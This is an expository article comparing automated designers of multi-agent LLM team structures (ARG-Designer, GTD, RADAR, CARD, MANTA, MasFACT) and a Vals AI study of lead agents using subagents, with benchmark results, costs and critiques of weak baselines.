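G-Designer can change who talks to whom, but not who is on the team. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Assemble Your Crew*, present ARG-Designer, which chooses both. It builds each team from nothing:

1. A text encoder turns the question and every role in a pool into vectors.
2. A small network combines the question with the roles chosen so far and gives each role a probability of being next. Stopping is one of the options.
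3. After drawing a role, a second network goes through the earlier agents one by one and decides whether each should send its output to the new agent.
4. The process repeats until the network chooses to stop or the team reaches its maximum size.
5. The finished team works on the question, and a summarizer writes the final answer.

The probability of a whole team is the product of the probabilities of these choices:

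P(team | question) = Πᵢ P(roleᵢ | question, team so far) × Πⱼ P(link from j to i | question, team so far, roleᵢ).

For example, the network might pick a programmer first with probability 0.6, add a tester with probability 0.5, link the programmer to the tester with probability 0.9, and then stop with probability 0.8. The probability of this two-agent team is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.8, or 21.6%. Links only run from earlier agents to later ones, so the team can't contain a loop.

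Because the network compares vectors, users can add roles without retraining it. In one example, Li and colleagues added a lawyer to the pool and asked about a contract, and the system put the lawyer at the centre of the team.

ARG-Designer is trained in two stages on 40 or 60 questions. In the first stage, it learns to reproduce large, densely linked teams that answered the training questions correctly. The second stage uses smaller teams, including teams that still succeed after the researchers remove an agent or a link. On GSM8K, the second stage cut token use by 34% and lowered accuracy by only 0.3 points.

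A correct answer is weak evidence that a topology is good. If a single agent can already solve a question, nearly any team will solve it too, so the example mostly shows that the topology did no harm. The smaller teams in the second stage are more informative because they show which agents and links the system could do without.

### A strong result against weak baselines

With GPT-4o, ARG-Designer averaged 92.8% over six benchmarks of general knowledge, maths and code. G-Designer averaged 90.0%, debate 87.5%, self-consistency 83.9% and a single call 80.8%. On GSM8K, ARG-Designer used about 3,100 prompt tokens per question, roughly half as many as G-Designer. On MMLU, it answered four more of the 153 questions correctly than G-Designer did.

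The single-agent scores that Li and colleagues report look too low. On GSM8K, self-consistency scored 81.6%, almost 5 points below one chain of thought, although voting normally helps on such problems. *RADAR* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports 85.9% for a single call to GPT-4o mini on the same six benchmarks, 5 points more than Li and colleagues report for the stronger GPT-4o. In the *RADAR* tests, ARG-Designer averaged 88.6% and self-consistency with five chains of thought averaged 87.3%, a gap of 1.3 points, compared with 8.9 in the ARG-Designer paper.

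### Conditions, diffusion and redundancy

Later work changes the information the program receives or how it draws the graph. A graph that works well for one model may not suit another, and *CARD* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem. CARD gives each agent a second description of current conditions, such as token prices and the reliability of its tools. If these conditions change, CARD computes new links without retraining.

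Two other systems use diffusion, a method best known from image generators, which start with noise and clean it up in small steps. *Dynamic Generation of Multi LLM Agents Communication Topologies with Graph Diffusion Models* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) applies it to a random graph of agents. Its system, GTD, draws five candidate graphs at each of 50 steps. A small network estimates the accuracy and cost of each one, so the system can continue from the best without running a real team at every step. Accuracy on GSM8K fell from 94.1% to 88.4% without these estimates, and to 89.7% when the system picked candidates at random.

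RADAR starts from an empty graph and adds agents step by step. It is also designed to avoid giving an agent several sources that are likely to repeat each other. It calculates an agent's number of effective sources by counting the agents that send it messages, then subtracting a penalty for links between senders with the same role. For example, an agent that receives messages from three others, two of them programmers joined by one link, has 3 − 1/3, or about 2.67, effective sources.

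The table shows average accuracy in percent. The averages cover different benchmarks, so only scores in the same row are comparable.

| Designer | Model | Best single-model baseline | Debate | Designer's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARG-Designer | GPT-4o | 83.9 (self-consistency) | 87.5 | 92.8 |
| GTD | GPT-4o mini | 81.9 (self-consistency) | 82.8 | 85.7 |
| RADAR | GPT-4o mini | 87.3 (self-consistency) | 87.5 | 90.3 |
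| CARD | Five models | 78.7 (chain of thought) | 78.9 | 83.9 |

All four designers beat debate, by 2.8 to 5.3 points. None of these comparisons included a single agent with the same compute as the team. The five-sample votes in the GTD and RADAR rows come closest, but the researchers did not match their token use to the teams'. CARD's comparison had no vote.

The designers' rankings also vary between papers. With the same model, GTD scored 94.1% on GSM8K in its own paper and 91.4% in the *RADAR* tests. On HumanEval, G-Designer averaged 86.5% over CARD's five models, slightly less than a single chain of thought at 87.7%. Several baseline scores in the GTD and RADAR papers are identical to two decimal places, which suggests that researchers took them from earlier work instead of rerunning the baselines. Small differences between a new method and such baselines may come from prompts and settings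 as much as from topology.

Designing a team also takes computation. GTD used about 400,000 tokens to collect training data for GSM8K, roughly a tenth of what it then used on the test questions. That proportion would be much larger if the designer handled only a few similar questions instead of thousands.

### Changing the team during the run

All these programs choose a topology before the agents start work. In *MANTA* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the system can revise it while they work. A planning model first proposes a team. After the team's first turn, an auditing model, without access to the correct answer, checks the record for signs of trouble, such as low confidence, a failed tool or two agents repeating the same action. If the audit finds a serious problem, the planner can make up to three changes, and the team takes one more turn.

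In one type of failure, several parallel agents tried to make the same change to a file or database. MANTA rearranged them into a chain so that the change happened only once. In a crafting task, three agents agreed while some issues were still open. MANTA added a link between the worker and the checker, and the revised team succeeded.

Huang and colleagues tested MANTA with Google's Gemma 4 31B on 30 tasks from each of five benchmarks, running each task three times. ADAS, the strongest competing method, uses a language model to propose and test designs before the real tasks begin. The table gives success rates in percent.

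| Benchmark | Single agent | Best fixed team | ADAS | MANTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 34.4 | 64.4 | 48.9 | 76.7 |
| StableToolBench | 74.4 | 85.6 | 77.8 | 82.2 |
| PlanCraft | 61.1 | 74.4 | 57.8 | 76.7 |
| WorkBench | 41.1 | 41.1 | 66.7 | 43.3 |
| MATH | 85.6 | 94.4 | 90.0 | 91.1 |

MANTA averaged 74.0% across five benchmarks, ADAS 68.2% and the single agent 59.3%. Nearly all of MANTA's lead over ADAS came from BrowseComp, a test of difficult web searches. On the other four benchmarks, MANTA averaged 73.3% and ADAS 73.1%. The best fixed team beat MANTA on two benchmarks, but the best team varied by benchmark, so a designer would have had to know which one to use.

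On the four benchmarks where Huang and colleagues counted tokens, MANTA used about 78,000 per task, 3.6 times as many as the single agent. They did not give the single agent the same token budget, so some of MANTA's 15-point advantage may come from extra searching and checking that one agent could also have done.

The audit had flagged 75 of the 117 runs that ended with a wrong answer. In the other 42, it found nothing in the record that looked wrong enough to trigger a repair, perhaps because the agents had agreed on the same mistake.

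### Designers that forget

A learned designer solves the transfer problem only if it also works on tasks unlike those it trained on. Huang and colleagues tested this by moving designs between PlanCraft and WorkBench. MASS, which optimizes prompts and links together, scored 46.7% on WorkBench with its WorkBench design and 0% with its PlanCraft design. On PlanCraft, it fell from 70.0% to 0% with the WorkBench design. AgentSquare, which assembles agents from ready-made modules, fell from 60.0% to 36.7% on WorkBench. ADAS lost nothing on WorkBench and 6.7 points on PlanCraft. MANTA, which carries over general lessons about when to use each structure, gained 6.7 points on WorkBench (two tasks out of 30) and lost nothing on PlanCraft.

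Retraining a designer on a new task can instead make it worse at earlier ones. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *MasFACT*, trained designers in sequence on factual questions, maths, code and questions that combine several documents. The designers had 200 examples of the first task and ten at each later stage. After learning the later tasks, G-Designer had lost an average of 7.0 points on the earlier ones, and ARG-Designer had lost 6.1. Wang and colleagues call this topology forgetting. As a designer adapts to new tasks, it stops producing the links that worked on old ones.

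Mixing old examples into the new training reduced the losses to 5.2 and 4.8 points, but on a sequence of maths tasks it raised ARG-Designer's loss from 3.9 points to 7.6. The researchers suggest that tasks that look similar may need incompatible teams, so training on both blurs the two patterns.

MasFACT instead stores topologies that have worked. For a new task, it finds the stored topology whose roles and links match best, then penalizes large departures from it. Adding this method to G-Designer cut the loss from 7.0 points to 2.5 and raised average accuracy from 41.8% to 46.5%.

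Even with their losses, G-Designer and ARG-Designer averaged about 42% on this sequence, compared with 36.1% for a fully connected fixed team. A single agent using chain of thought with examples in its prompt also forgot, losing 5.6 points over the same sequence, so the problem is not unique to topologies. The results show that a designer trained once will need maintenance as its tasks change, including checks on tasks it used to handle well.

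### A lead agent that creates helpers

A lead agent reads the task and can start helpers, usually called subagents, and combine what they return. It needs no separate designer and no training on graphs. A lead agent with subagents has beaten BenchAgent's fixed designs on GAIA, but not under equal conditions.

Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (October 2026) gives a more controlled comparison. It tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on Vibe Code Bench, where a system builds a complete web application from a written specification. Automated browser agents then click through the application, and the score is the share of tests it passes. Each model built 50 applications alone and 50 as the lead of a team, at both medium and maximum reasoning effort. A lead could run up to five subagents at once.

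| Model and effort | Score, alone | Score, team | Cost per app, alone | Cost per app, team | Minutes, alone | Minutes, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sol, medium | 77.6% | 84.9% | $1.22 | $3.07 | 12.4 | 11.9 |
| Sol, maximum | 89.0% | 90.4% | $4.82 | $8.54 | 38.4 | 27.6 |
| Opus, medium | 91.5% | 91.2% | $4.08 | $9.10 | 20.3 | 26.6 |
| Opus, maximum | 89.8% | 93.2% | $23.77 | $122 | 74.7 | 174.1 |

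Teams cost between 1.8 and 5.1 times as much as single agents. Only the 7.3-point gain for Sol at medium effort was statistically significant (p = 0.005), and it would remain significant after a correction for four comparisons. The other results don't rule out a benefit. For Opus at maximum effort, the 95% interval runs from a loss of 1.4 points to a gain of 8.3, but the team cost almost $100 more per application than the single agent.

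Sol's score also improved without a team. Raising a single Sol agent to maximum effort added 11.4 points, though it cost $1.75 more per application than the medium-effort team and took three times as long. A single Opus agent at medium effort cost $4.08 and scored 91.5%, slightly above Sol's maximum-effort team, which cost $8.54. Vals AI did not test a single Sol agent at the same price as its medium-effort team, so we can't say which would have scored higher.

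Most of the extra cost came from rereading, because each subagent has its own copy of the specification and its own working history, which the system sends to the model again at every call. At maximum effort, Opus's subagents read a median of 224 million stored tokens per application, while a single Opus agent read 55 million.

The two models also organized their teams differently. Sol split the application among parallel subagents within minutes and tested the result itself. Opus usually wrote an agreement on how the parts should fit together, then started successive groups of agents to build and test them. This explains why its teams took longer despite having more agents.

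Both leads had instructions to split the work, delegate the parts, and then integrate and check them. The experiment therefore tests how well a lead runs a team it has been told to form. It gives less evidence of whether a lead can judge when to work alone, the ability that would solve the transfer problem.

### When to take the helpers out

Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) gives a general reason to remove parts of a system over time. The software around a model contains assumptions about what the model can't do alone, and "those assumptions grow stale as Claude gets more capable". The same reasoning applies to teams. A separate planner is useful if the main agent plans badly, but once a newer model plans well, the planner adds a handover and another history to reread.

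The measured gains fit this argument. RADAR's advantage over a single agent on MMLU was 5.1 points with GPT-4o mini and 1.4 points with the stronger DeepSeek-R1. In the Vals AI test, Sol's gain from a team fell from 7.3 points to 1.4 when the agents reasoned for longer. But stronger agents have less room to improve on these tests, so a smaller gain doesn't prove that helpers have become useless.

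Helper agents can be worth keeping even when a very capable model could do the work alone. Anthropic's *Subagents in the SDK* lists three uses for them: isolating context, running tasks in parallel and applying specialized instructions. For instance, a subagent might read a hundred files and return one paragraph, which keeps the main agent's history short.

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, includes a subagent for this kind of search. It can read files but not change them, and the main agent decides when to use it. Users can turn off all delegation, or remove only the built-in subagents for exploring and planning, in which case the main agent reads the files itself. Users can therefore run the same tasks with and without subagents before deciding whether the subagents are worth using.

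### What people still decide

Both approaches automate part of the design and leave the rest to people. For example, Li and colleagues had GPT-4 write the role profiles for ARG-Designer, but the program could only choose from those roles. In the company system described in *Building an internal agent*, engineers write each subagent's prompt, list its tools and specify which agents may call it.

People also set the form of the messages. MANTA's agents exchange short reports with fields for the answer, evidence, confidence and unresolved issues. In *Building an internal agent*, a call to a subagent contains the subagent's name, a prompt and a set of files. The lead agent chooses which files to pass on, but not the form of the call. In the Vals AI test, however, Opus wrote its own agreement about how the parts of an application should connect.

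Budgets limit every design. ARG-Designer has a maximum team size, and MANTA may start with five agents and grow to ten. In the Vals AI test, subagents could not create more subagents. Such limits can decide the outcome, because a lead agent that is allowed only five helpers can't find out that a task needs fifty.

The measure of success has the widest effect, because it determines what the system learns to build. G-Designer and ARG-Designer need training questions whose answers someone can grade. Many real tasks, such as writing a strategy or maintaining software for years, can't be graded at the time. MANTA doesn't need grades because it learns from the process, and it counts a run as clean if the audit finds no problem and the agents confidently agree. As Huang and colleagues acknowledge, agents can also agree on a wrong answer, and MANTA would then store the team that produced it as a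 good example.
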